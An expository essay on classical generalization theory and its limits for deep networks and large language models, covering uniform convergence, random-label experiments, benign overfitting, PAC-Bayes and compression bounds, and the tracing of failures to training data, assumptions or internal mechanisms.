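# Classical Learning Theory and the Tracing of Failures in Large Neural Networks

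## What classical theory promises and what tracing a failure requires

Statistical learning theory studies when a model fitted to a sample of data will do well on data outside the sample. A related part of statistics studies how much each data point affects a fit, so that an analyst can find the few observations behind an odd result. Both developed around small models, such as a straight line fitted to scattered points. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, credit the classical theories with clean end-to-end guarantees for simple learning systems, but observe that neural networks learn better than those theories "can guarantee or explain".

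A neural network is a function built from many layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers in it, called parameters, until its outputs fit the data. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions of parameters and sometimes fail badly, for instance by citing papers that do not exist. An engineer facing such a failure would like to know how often to expect it and why it happened. Classical theory can help answer both questions, but only where its assumptions hold, and large language models violate several of them.

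### The basic quantities

A spam filter makes a convenient example. The filter takes in a message and returns a label, and a *loss* scores each answer: 0 if the label is right, 1 if it is wrong. Write $\ell(h, z)$ for the loss of a function $h$ on an example $z$, where $z$ is a message together with its correct label. Given $n$ training examples, the *training risk* is the average loss on them:

$$\hat R(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h, z_i)$$

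The *population risk*, $R(h)$, is the average loss on new examples from the distribution the model is meant for, here all the mail that will ever reach the filter. We cannot compute it because we don't have future mail. The *generalization gap* is $R(h) - \hat R(h)$. A positive gap means that the filter does worse on new mail than on its training mail.

The *hypothesis class* $H$ is the set of functions from which the learning algorithm picks one, such as all filters that look for up to five suspicious words, or all settings of a given network's parameters. The theory also assumes that the examples are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed), meaning that they all come from one fixed distribution and no example influences another.

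Lecture notes on the blog Windows on Theory describe machine learning as a series of "leaky pipelines". A developer wants a system that works in the world but settles for good scores on a test distribution. In practice, the developer minimizes a proxy loss on a finite sample, using an algorithm that may not reach the minimum. Each step can introduce errors. The generalization gap concerns only the difference between performance on the sample and performance on the distribution it came from, which is where the classical theorems are strongest.

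### A bound for a finite class

Start with a single function $h$, fixed before anyone looks at the data. Its losses on $n$ i.i.d. examples are independent numbers between 0 and 1, and their average should settle near $R(h)$, much as the average answer in a poll settles near the opinion of the electorate. Hoeffding's inequality puts a number on this:

$$P\big(R(h) - \hat R(h) \ge \varepsilon\big) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

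With 10,000 examples, the chance that the training risk understates the population risk by two percentage points or more is at most $e^{-8}$, about 1 in 3,000.

A learning algorithm, however, picks its function after seeing the data, and the inequality does not cover a function chosen this way. Suppose 1,000 filters label messages by tossing coins. On ten training messages, the chance that at least one filter gets all ten right is about 62%. An algorithm that picks the best performer will therefore often choose a filter with a training risk of zero and a population risk of one half.

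The remedy is to require that no function in the class has a large gap, so that the choice cannot matter. The union bound caps the probability that at least one of several events happens at the sum of their separate probabilities. Applied to one bad event per function, it gives:

$$P\big(\text{some } h \in H \text{ has } R(h) - \hat R(h) \ge \varepsilon\big) \le |H|\, e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

For 1,000 functions and a gap of two points, the ceiling rises from 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 3. That is the price of looking at a thousand candidates instead of one. Now set the right-hand side equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solve for $\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every function in the class satisfies:

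$$R(h) - \hat R(h) \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 1,000 functions $\ln|H|$ is 6.91, and for $\delta = 0.05$ the second logarithm is 3.00. Their sum is about 9.9, and dividing it by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.022. So if the algorithm picks a filter with 3% training errors, it will make at most 5.2% errors on new mail, unless the sample was one of the unlucky 5%. A class of a million functions would raise the gap only from 2.2 to 2.9 percentage points, because the gap depends on the logarithm of the class size. Halving the gap requires four times as much data.

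Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves the two-sided version, which also limits how far the training risk can overstate the population risk. This version replaces $\ln|H|$ with $\ln(2|H|)$, which raises the bound here to 2.3 points. Zhao also gives a much sharper result for a favorable case. If some function in the class makes no errors at all, and the algorithm returns a function with no training errors, then the returned function's population risk is at most $(\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta))/n$, or 0.1% with the same numbers. This holds because a function with a true error rate of $\varepsilon$ makes no mistakes on $n$ independent examples with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$, so a function with a high error rate is unlikely to fit all the training data.

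Results of this kind are called *generalization bounds*, which are proven upper limits on population risk that hold with a stated probability. They rely on *uniform convergence*, which means that training risk is close to population risk for every function in a class at once. If the square root above exceeds 1, the upper limit on the error rate is over 100%. Such a bound is correct but useless, and mathematicians call it *vacuous*.

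The proof assumes i.i.d. examples, a loss between 0 and 1, and a class fixed before the data arrive. It assumes nothing about what the functions are or how the algorithm chooses among them. The result is therefore very general but also loose, since a function the algorithm would never pick counts as much toward $|H|$ as one it picks every time.

Most classes in use are infinite, because a parameter can take any real value, so $\ln|H|$ is no help. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis replaced the number of functions with the number of different ways a class can label a finite set of points. A class *shatters* a set of points if it can produce every possible labeling of them, and its *VC dimension* $k$ is the size of the largest set it shatters. Straight lines in the plane can split three points (not all in a row) in all eight ways, but they cannot split any four points in all sixteen, so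 $k = 3$. On sets larger than $k$, the number of labelings grows only polynomially. On 10,000 points, lines produce at most about 167 billion of the $2^{10,000}$ conceivable labelings, and the natural logarithm of 167 billion is only about 26. A union bound over labelings, with some extra work to handle the points outside the sample, gives a gap of order $\sqrt{(k\ln(n/k) + \ln(1/\delta))/n}$. VC dimension differs from the number of parameters. Zhao gives the example of $\mathrm{sign}(\sin(ax))$, a family of functions with one parameter and infinite VC dimension. But for networks of simple threshold units, the standard upper bound on VC dimension grows slightly faster than the number of parameters, and the bound on the gap becomes vacuous when parameters far outnumber examples.

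### How a large language model departs from this picture

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first phase of training, developers adjust the network to predict each token in a huge body of text from the ones before it. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the true token. This loss has no upper limit, which breaks one condition of the proof. The dependence between tokens is a deeper problem. In "Yesterday, the weather was", each word narrows down the next, so a trillion tokens of text are not a trillion independent observations.

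One repair is to include a measure of the dependence in the bound. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) treats text as a Markov chain, a process in which the next token depends only on a limited stretch of earlier ones. Its bound on the expected gap is proportional to $\sqrt{\tau I/m}$, where $m$ is the number of training tokens, $I$ measures how much information the learned parameters contain about the training data, and $\tau$ is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps after which the start of the chain no longer matters. All else equal, a chain that takes 100 times as long to mix needs 100 times as much text for the same bound.

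Another repair assumes independence between documents instead of between tokens. In *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026) let each token depend on earlier tokens and on a hidden context, such as "friends in a bar", that changes from document to document. Only the documents are independent, and the test documents come from the same distribution as the training documents. The three researchers offer this model as a starting point for analysis and do not claim that it would generate realistic text. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) divides text into chunks the length of the model's context window (the most text it can take in at once) and treats each chunk as one independent data point, though it calls the i.i.d. assumption a "severe theoretical weakness" for language. This treatment is reasonable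 for pretraining loss, which is an average over such chunks. According to the same paper, it does not extend to the model's capabilities, because most capability tests concern long answers to a prompt. Web pages also contain text copied or quoted from one another, so treating documents as independent is an approximation.

Pretraining yields a model that continues text. Developers then turn it into an assistant by post-training, during which the training data may no longer come from a fixed distribution. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates off-policy methods, which train the model on text from outside sources, such as human demonstrations, from on-policy methods, which train it on text the current model generates. Reinforcement learning is commonly on-policy. The model generates answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and an update makes highly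 rated answers more likely. The updated model generates different answers, so the next batch of training data comes from a different distribution. Each token also becomes part of the input for the next, so a small change early in an answer can lead to text unlike anything in earlier batches.

The scores often come from a reward model, a second network fitted to human comparisons between answers. A generalization bound for the reward model would cover answers like those people compared, but training pushes the language model toward any answers the reward model scores highly, including kinds the bound doesn't cover. Zhao's monograph gives length as an example. Annotators often prefer detailed answers because the terse ones leave out important qualifications. A reward model fitted to their choices may score answers higher for being long, and optimization can then produce answers that are long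 and less useful. This failure comes from optimization moving the answers away from the sample, rather than from bad luck in sampling.

Then people use the model, on prompts that nobody sampled. They bring new laws, unfamiliar software tools and deliberate attempts to break it, and even *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), whose theorem relies on a shared prompt distribution, calls that assumption unrealistic. A difference between the data behind a guarantee and the data met in use is a *distribution shift*. Zhao writes the risk under the new distribution $Q$ as the risk under the training distribution $P$ plus a term for the change:

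$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P \to Q}(f)$$

Classical bounds limit the first term, but no useful bound on the second is possible without some assumption that links $P$ to $Q$. To see why, suppose a kind of input occurs under $Q$ but never under $P$. Two worlds can agree on every training example and still have opposite correct answers for that kind of input. The learner gets the same data in both worlds and produces the same model, so the model must be wrong in at least one of them.

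### Guarantees and explanations

A *guarantee* that limits how often failures occur can easily exist without an *explanation* of why a particular failure occurred, and vice versa.

Hoeffding's inequality can bound the error rate of a finished language model. Suppose the model answers 10,000 fresh prompts, drawn i.i.d. from a fixed source and not used in its training, and a grader marks each answer right or wrong. Because the model was fixed before these prompts were drawn, the inequality applies with $|H| = 1$. With 95% probability, the true error rate on that source is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one, regardless of how many parameters the model has or how it was trained. This guarantee takes fairly little work to obtain, but it doesn't explain any of the wrong answers. It also no longer applies if the prompts start to come from a different source. If the developer uses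 the same 10,000 prompts to choose among many models, the union bound is needed again.

Suppose a spam filter deletes every invoice from one company, and an engineer traces the failure to forty of the company's messages that someone had mislabeled as spam. After she corrects the labels and retrains the filter, the invoices arrive. She can explain that failure well, but she still doesn't know how many other senders have the same problem.

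More precise bounds would still not show which messages a model gets wrong. An error rate of 5.2% allows for about 520 mistakes in 10,000 messages, and the theorem holds equally well whichever 520 messages those are.

### Three senses of tracing

Tracing a failure means finding a factor that, if it had been different, would have prevented the failure. This factor may be in the training data, an assumption, or the workings of the network.

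A translation program keeps translating the name of a cheese as the name of a town because of a few dozen bad sentence pairs in its training data. A copy trained without those pairs gets the word right, which proves that they caused the error. This is called tracing a failure to training data. Retraining a large language model once for every suspect example is too expensive, so researchers have to estimate what retraining would do.

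A failure can also be traced to a violated assumption rather than to particular training examples. For example, a program that reads X-rays does well at the hospital that supplied its training images and badly at another hospital with a different scanner. The guarantee depends on the assumption that new images come from the same distribution as the training images, and the second hospital's images do not. Such a diagnosis is easy to make, because some assumption nearly always fails for a large network. To count as a trace, it needs evidence that the failure goes away when the assumption holds again, for instance when the second hospital borrows a scanner of the first type.

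The third sense is tracing a failure to a mechanism inside the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions image models that identify fish by the fingers of the people holding them. If such a model misses a trout on a plate, a researcher might locate the internal signal that responds to fingers, switch it on artificially, and see whether the label changes to "fish". The error can also be traced in the other two senses, since the training photographs came from anglers and a dinner plate falls outside their distribution. Which trace is most useful depends on the intended repair. A developer who can collect new photographs wants the first kind, while one who can only edit the finished network needs the mechanism.

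Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for such mechanisms. Sharkey and colleagues hold that researchers understand how a network makes decisions only if knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. Much of the work resembles reverse engineering software. A researcher splits the network into parts, proposes what each part does, and tests the proposal. Splitting the network is itself hard because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for *features*, patterns of activity that each stand for one thing, and for *circuits*, the structures through which features combine. For example, they found that a small network trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) had learned a method that uses Fourier transforms, which they understood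 only in retrospect. In work of this type, researchers study how a network solves a whole class of problems, so after finding a circuit they may still have to show that it produced a particular failure. Simon and colleagues describe the field as still largely qualitative, with an ambitious camp that hopes for a full explanatory theory and a pragmatic camp that mostly wants targeted interventions for particular cases.

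## Networks that fit random labels

The bound for a finite class covers neural networks too, because a computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits. A network with one million 32-bit parameters has $2^{32,000,000}$ possible settings, so $\ln|H|$ is about 22.2 million. With 50,000 training examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound on the generalization gap is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{22{,}180{,}710 + 3}{100{,}000}} \approx 14.9$$

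An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound is vacuous. Lowering it to 0.1 would require about 1.1 billion examples, yet networks of this size often do well on new images after training on 50,000. A 2016 experiment made it much harder to argue that the bound is loose only because it counts huge numbers of functions that training would never produce.

### The experiment

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained several image networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories such as frogs and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same optimizer and settings. Because the random labels had no relation to the images, the researchers expected training to stall or slow down sharply.

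Instead, the networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only slightly longer. On new images they did no better than guessing, which gets 10% right. These are the results without regularization, the name for techniques that discourage overfitting, such as a penalty on large parameters:

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
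|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily toward 90% as the share of random labels grew. So the networks used whatever regularity was left and memorized the rest. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels.

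This result shows that any bound that depends only on the hypothesis class, the sample size and the confidence level is too loose to be useful for these networks. Such a bound must hold for every distribution, including one in which the labels are unrelated to the images. On that distribution, the Inception network has a generalization gap of about 90 percentage points, so a valid bound for its class cannot be much below 0.9. The same bound applies when the labels are true and the actual gap is 14 points.

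*Rademacher complexity*, a standard refinement of VC dimension, leads to the same conclusion. It measures how well the best function in a class can match coin tosses:

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(H) = \mathbb E_\sigma\left[\max_{h \in H} \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i h(x_i)\right]$$

Here each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $h$ outputs $+1$ or $-1$. If, for every sequence of signs, the class contains an $h$ that matches it exactly, the complexity is 1, and the corresponding bound on the gap is at least 1. Zhang and colleagues inferred from their experiments that the complexity of such networks is close to 1.

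"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" also proves that a network with one hidden layer can fit any labels on $n$ distinct inputs of $d$ numbers each, using only $2n + d$ weights. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 2,352 numbers each, this comes to 102,352 weights. The proof projects the images onto a line so that no two coincide, and places one hidden unit just before each point. Each unit outputs zero for every point to its left, so one can work from left to right, choosing each unit's weight to correct the next label without changing the earlier ones.

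Regularization improves test accuracy but does not account for most of the performance. With random cropping and a penalty on large parameters, the Inception network's test accuracy on true labels rose only from 85.75% to 89.05%. The effect was larger on ImageNet, where test accuracy fell from 77.84% to 59.80% without regularizers, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Regularization could support the classical account if it kept training within a simpler part of the class, but the ImageNet network could still fit 91% of the random labels with two of its three regularizers switched on.

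A network that fits random labels can learn properties of the images as well as memorize the labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained first on randomly labeled CIFAR-10 images and then on new images with real labels. The first phase sometimes helped the second because the network had already learned some of these properties. Under other conditions it hurt, because the later layers had specialized in the random task.

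### Counting only the functions that training reaches

A network trained on true labels never learns the functions that fit random ones, so a defender of uniform convergence could restrict it to the functions that the algorithm reaches on the real distribution. Many bounds published after 2016 follow this idea by replacing the parameter count with a measure of the trained parameters, such as their distance from their starting values.

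Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested how such bounds change with more data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, updating the parameters after every example. Test error fell with the sample size $n$ roughly as $n^{-0.43}$, while two published bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. With ten times as much data, the error falls by a factor of about 2.7 and the bounds rise by a factor of at least 4.8. Both bounds have $\sqrt n$ in the denominator, but their numerators contain the product of the layers' *spectral norms*. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch an input. The product grew roughly in proportion to $n$, which more than cancels the $\sqrt n$. The parameters' distance from their starting values also grew, at least as fast as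 $n^{0.4}$. The bounds scaled better with $n$ when each update used a larger batch of examples, so the growth is not universal.

Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a case in which no uniform convergence bound can work, however carefully one narrows the class. A linear classifier receives inputs with two parts. The signal part is $2y\mathbf u$, where $y$ is the label ($+1$ or $-1$) and $\mathbf u$ is a fixed vector of squared length $1/n$. The noise part is $D$ independent Gaussian numbers, each with variance $32/D$, where $D$ is much larger than $n$. Starting from zero, gradient descent reaches the weights $2n\mathbf u$ for the signal and $\sum_i y_i \mathbf x_i$ for the noise, where $\mathbf x_i$ is the noise part of example $i$.

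An example's score is the classifier's output multiplied by the correct label, so a positive score means a correct answer. The signal always contributes $4n\|\mathbf u\|^2 = 4$. For a training example, the noise weights contain a copy of that example's own noise, which adds about 32, for a total of about 36. A new example's noise is nearly orthogonal to the weights, so the score stays near 4 and the answer is still right. Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set $S$ gives a second dataset, $S'$. Each example in $S'$ scores about $4 - 32 = -28$, so the classifier gets all of them wrong.

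$S'$ does no practical harm, because nobody will ever draw it by chance after training on $S$. However, Gaussian noise is symmetric, so $S'$ is exactly as likely a training set as $S$. Uniform convergence lets us exclude a fraction $\delta$ of possible training sets as unlucky, but we must exclude the same ones for every function. If $\delta$ is at most 1/4, both $S$ and $S'$ remain with probability at least 1/2. The function learned from such an $S$ has a population risk near 0 and an average loss of 1 on $S'$. A uniform bound must cover that difference, so it must be close to 1. Restricting the function class further cannot help, because the argument uses only functions that the algorithm reaches and that do well on new data.

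Nagarajan and Kolter drew points from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to tell the spheres apart. Its test error fell as the training set grew. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and relabeled it to match, and the network misclassified every moved point. They conjecture that deep networks learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny irregularities around the training points.

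Their proof applies to two-sided bounds, which limit the gap in both directions, and they do not rule out that uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularization. The proof also does not contradict the classical theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that the theorem is about whole learning problems, while the puzzle is about one algorithm on one distribution.

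*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) avoids this construction by considering only functions that fit the training data exactly. The function learned from $S$ does not fit $S'$, so the bound does not have to cover its gap on $S'$. In linear regression, this approach gives conditions under which a function that fits noisy data exactly still predicts well.

### How a model can fit noise at little cost

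Linear regression with more features than examples already shows how an exact fit to noise can be harmless, which researchers call *benign overfitting*. If there are $n$ examples and $d > n$ features, infinitely many coefficient vectors $w$ fit the labels exactly. When gradient descent starts from $w = 0$, each update adds a linear combination of the training inputs to $w$, so the result is also such a combination. Any other exact fit differs from it by a vector orthogonal to all the training inputs, which can only increase the norm. Gradient descent therefore finds the exact fit with the smallest norm. This preference for a kind of simplicity is *implicit* because the training objective has no term that penalizes large norms.

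Suppose each input has one strong feature $s_i$, equal to $+1$ or $-1$, and $D$ faint ones, which are independent and have a combined squared length of about $\rho$. The label $y_i$ depends on the strong feature plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If $D$ is much larger than $n$, the faint parts of different inputs are nearly orthogonal, and the smallest-norm fit gives the strong feature a coefficient of about:

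$$\hat w = \frac{1}{n+\rho}\sum_{i=1}^n s_i y_i$$

If $\rho$ is small compared with $n$, this is close to the ordinary average a statistician would use if only the strong feature existed. The fit then corrects each remaining error $r_i$ by adding $r_i/\rho$ times the faint part of input $i$ to the coefficients. This correction changes the prediction on example $i$ but has almost no effect on other inputs. On a new input, all $n$ corrections together add a squared error of about $\frac1D\sum_i r_i^2$, or roughly $\sigma^2 n/D$. With 100 examples and 100,000 faint features, fitting the noise exactly adds a squared error of about a thousandth of the noise variance.

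In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) found the general conditions under which the smallest-norm fit is nearly optimal. These conditions use two measures of *effective rank*, which describe how the variation in the inputs is spread over different directions. The directions that are unimportant for prediction must greatly outnumber the examples, as the faint features do here. If there are too few, the corrections for different examples interfere with one another and make new predictions less accurate.

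Such interference also helps explain *double descent*. As a modeler adds parameters, test error often falls, then rises to a peak near the point where the model can just fit all the training data, then falls again. Classical textbooks describe the first fall and the rise. For linear regression with $d$ independent Gaussian features of equal variance, the extra squared error due to noise is:

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-d-1} \ \text{ for } d < n-1, \qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{d-n-1} \ \text{ for } d > n+1$$

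With 100 examples, the error from noise is about $\sigma^2$ at 50 features, $10\sigma^2$ at 90, $11\sigma^2$ at 110, $\sigma^2$ at 200, and $0.11\sigma^2$ at 1,000. Near 100 features there is little or no choice of fit, and the training inputs barely vary in some directions, so matching the noise requires very large coefficients. With many more features, gradient descent can find a fit with small coefficients.

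But more features are not always better. In this example, with 1,000 equally strong features, the smallest-norm fit would recover only about a tenth of the true coefficient vector's squared length, because the 100 examples span only 100 of the 1,000 dimensions. The total error falls to a useful level only if the signal lies mostly in a few strong directions or the extra features bring new information.

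The smallest norm is also a poor general definition of simplicity. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with a linear method, with a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. When they first transformed the images with a standard filter, the norm rose to 390 but the error fell to 0.6%. The choice of norm matters too. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) reports that when a fit minimizes the sum of absolute coefficients, whether overfitting is benign can depend on whether the data are Gaussian.

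### Whether any of this requires a new theory

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of this is new or specific to neural networks. Wilson traces double descent back to at least 1989. A polynomial of order 150 also shows benign overfitting if its penalty grows with the order of each term. It fits structured data with a simple curve and can still fit pure noise exactly. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method, reproduces the CIFAR-10 results with partly random labels. Wilson calls the common ingredient a *soft inductive bias*, meaning that the modeler allows every function but prefers some, rather than excluding the complicated ones in advance.

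An old variant of the finite-class bound rewards exactly such a preference. Before seeing the data, assign each function a weight $P(h)$ so that the weights sum to at most 1, and allow each function a share $\delta P(h)$ of the failure probability. The union bound then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ for all functions at once:

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

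The bound no longer depends on the size of the class. If the weights favor functions with short descriptions, a function that compresses to $C$ bits adds roughly $C \ln 2$ to the numerator.

This bound does distinguish true labels from random ones. Fifty thousand random ten-way labels contain about 166,000 bits of information, so a network that reproduces them must contain at least as many. With a description of that length, the square root is 1.07 and the bound is vacuous, as it should be. A network trained on true labels may compress much further, but its description would have to shrink to about 1,440 bits to bound the gap at 0.1. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters, so useful values are achievable.

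Nagarajan and Kolter's result is compatible with this one, because a compression bound applies to the function that the compressed file computes. In their linear example, setting the noise weights to zero leaves a classifier with few parameters, a small test error and a useful bound. But they prove that uniform convergence cannot extend that bound to the original classifier. Whether a compression bound explains the network people use therefore depends on how much compression changed it.

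Wilson doubts that the details of gradient descent matter much. In experiments he cites, researchers drew parameters at random until they found a setting with low training loss, and the resulting networks generalized about as well as those trained by gradient descent. He argues that this happens because simple solutions take up far more of the parameter space than complicated ones, and that their share grows as networks get larger. He calls the reason for this growth an open question. He also grants that neural networks are distinctive in other ways, above all in learning their own features from data, while most other methods use fixed ones.

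In *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, Boaz Barak argues, mainly from the features networks learn, that deep learning differs in kind from statistical fitting. He compares fitting a curve with teaching mathematics to a student. Fitting a mixture of two data sources is harder than fitting either one, while a student who practices algebra doesn't get worse at calculus. Barak finds that networks trained on unlabeled data resemble the student. More varied data improves them, quite different training losses give similar results, and what they learn is useful for other tasks. In one experiment, he and his coauthors joined the early layers of a network trained without labels to the later layers of one trained with labels, and lost little accuracy.

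The comparison is suggestive, but it does not yield a bound. Barak says that he has no full theory of deep learning and suspects that none exists, and he contrasts networks only with the classical statistics in textbooks. Zhao also holds that no single classical framework explains the success of deep learning. Barak and Wilson disagree less than they seem to, because Wilson's bounds concern new data from the training distribution, while Barak is mostly interested in what a network can do beyond its training task, where those bounds give no guarantee.

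Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, challenge Wilson's position on different grounds. They separate a classical *norm* from a classical *explanation*. The norm is that anyone who wants a guarantee should use a simple class of functions or give up some fit in exchange for simplicity. Networks that fit random labels don't refute this norm, because the theorems behind it are still true. The explanation is that a given method generalizes well because it follows the norm. This explanation fails for networks that can fit anything and give up no fit, yet do well on new data.

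The new explanation is that training picks a simple function from a complicated class. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of whole classes. A small class of only complicated functions has the same guarantee as a small class of simple ones. Whether a single function counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it, and they know of no comparable theorem connecting this kind of simplicity to generalization. They argue that compression bounds are tight only if functions that fit the data happen to be short in the chosen language, which is an assumption about the data.

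The guarantee holds despite this objection. Anyone can choose a language in advance, compress a trained network and compute a valid bound, whatever the world is like. But the bound does not explain why networks trained on photographs compress well. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several possible explanations: the world may be simple, people may collect data in ways that make the data simple, or particular kinds of data may have a structure that suits particular networks. They cite work by Teney and others, who find that a common type of network has a bias toward simplicity that is nearly ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for data in tables. If that is right, an engineer whose network does badly on tables could test whether this bias is the cause by changing it and checking whether the errors go away.

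## Compression bounds for language models

The weighted union bound charges a function for the length of its own description, however large the class it comes from. To use it, a researcher first fixes a decoder, a program that turns a file of bits into a working model. After seeing the data, the researcher trains a model by any method at all, compresses it to a file of $C$ bits, and measures the training risk of the model that the decoder rebuilds. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

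$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The term $2\ln C$ accounts for marking where the file ends, and it hardly matters for long files. If we ignore it, 50,000 examples and a gap of 0.1 allow a file of only 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes. This limit grows in proportion to the number of examples. A trillion examples, if they behaved as independent, would allow about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly the size of a language model with 7 billion parameters at 4 bits each. So the bound is useful only with a small file, a large number of examples, or both.

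### The PAC-Bayes bound

Many of these results go by the name PAC-Bayes, which combines "probably approximately correct" with the Bayesian habit of starting from a prior. The prior $P$ is a distribution over functions, fixed before the data arrive. After training, the researcher chooses a second distribution $Q$, called the posterior, and makes each prediction with a function drawn at random from $Q$. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every choice of $Q$ satisfies:

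$$\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\,R(h) \le \mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\,\hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The penalty depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far $Q$ has moved from $P$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\,\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}$$

If $Q$ puts all its weight on one function $h$, the divergence is $\ln(1/P(h))$. If the prior $P$ also gives a function with a $C$-bit description the weight $2^{-C}$, the divergence is $C\ln 2$. The description-length bound is therefore the single-function case, apart from small logarithmic terms.

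Spreading $Q$ over more parameter settings can reduce the number of bits needed. Suppose the prior treats 1,024 settings of a parameter as equally likely. Specifying one of them takes 10 bits. If 256 of the settings work equally well, $Q$ can spread over all 256, which takes only $\log_2(1024/256) = 2$ bits. A network whose loss barely changes when its parameters move a little therefore gets a better bound than a network that needs exact values.

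Langford and Caruana used this idea in 2001 for networks with two hidden units. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, extended it to networks with millions of parameters trained on tens of thousands of examples, such as the MNIST digits. They searched for the $Q$ that minimized the bound. The resulting bound was non-vacuous, but it applies to a network with random noise in its parameters rather than the one that ordinary training returns.

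Bounds on MNIST have since become much tighter. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, report a PAC-Bayes bound of 2.28% for a noisy network with a test error of 0.82%. They trained a network on a fifth of the training data before adding the noise. The divergence was only 4.68, or about 7 bits, because the remaining data changed the network very little.

### Documents as examples

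Language models add a difficulty, since their usual loss, here measured in bits, has no upper limit. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, solve this by mixing the model's predictions with uniform guessing. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a mixing weight $\alpha$, the new model predicts:

$$p_h(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = (1-\alpha)\,p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}) + \frac{\alpha}{V}$$

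The loss now lies in a range of width $\Delta = \log_2(1 + (1-\alpha)V/\alpha)$, and $\Delta$ multiplies the square root in the bound. For GPT-2, an early language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, $\alpha = 0.1$ gives a range of 18.8 bits. Guessing uniformly has a loss of 15.6 bits per token, so a bound above that is vacuous.

Lotfi and colleagues counted each document as one example, and their training data, OpenWebText, has about 8 million documents. With the range above, the penalty stays below 5 bits per token only if the model's file is at most about 200 kilobytes. Even the smallest GPT-2 takes up more than 200 megabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so it would have to shrink a thousandfold.

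Lotfi and colleagues trained models from scratch in a compact form, which they call SubLoRA, because compressing a finished model that far would ruin it. SubLoRA builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which writes the change to a large matrix of parameters as the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 and a rank of 4, this takes 8,000 numbers instead of a million. SubLoRA computes these numbers from an even shorter vector by a fixed random projection, and training adjusts only that vector. The final file holds a rounded version of the vector and a random seed, from which the decoder regenerates the projection and the starting parameters.

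Combining LoRA with a random projection gave the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, including models with more than 800 million parameters. With LoRA alone, the bound on the share of wrongly predicted tokens was vacuous, and with the random projection alone, the training loss stayed high. Larger models had better bounds than smaller ones, which Lotfi and colleagues take as evidence against the claim that large models are merely better at repeating their training data.

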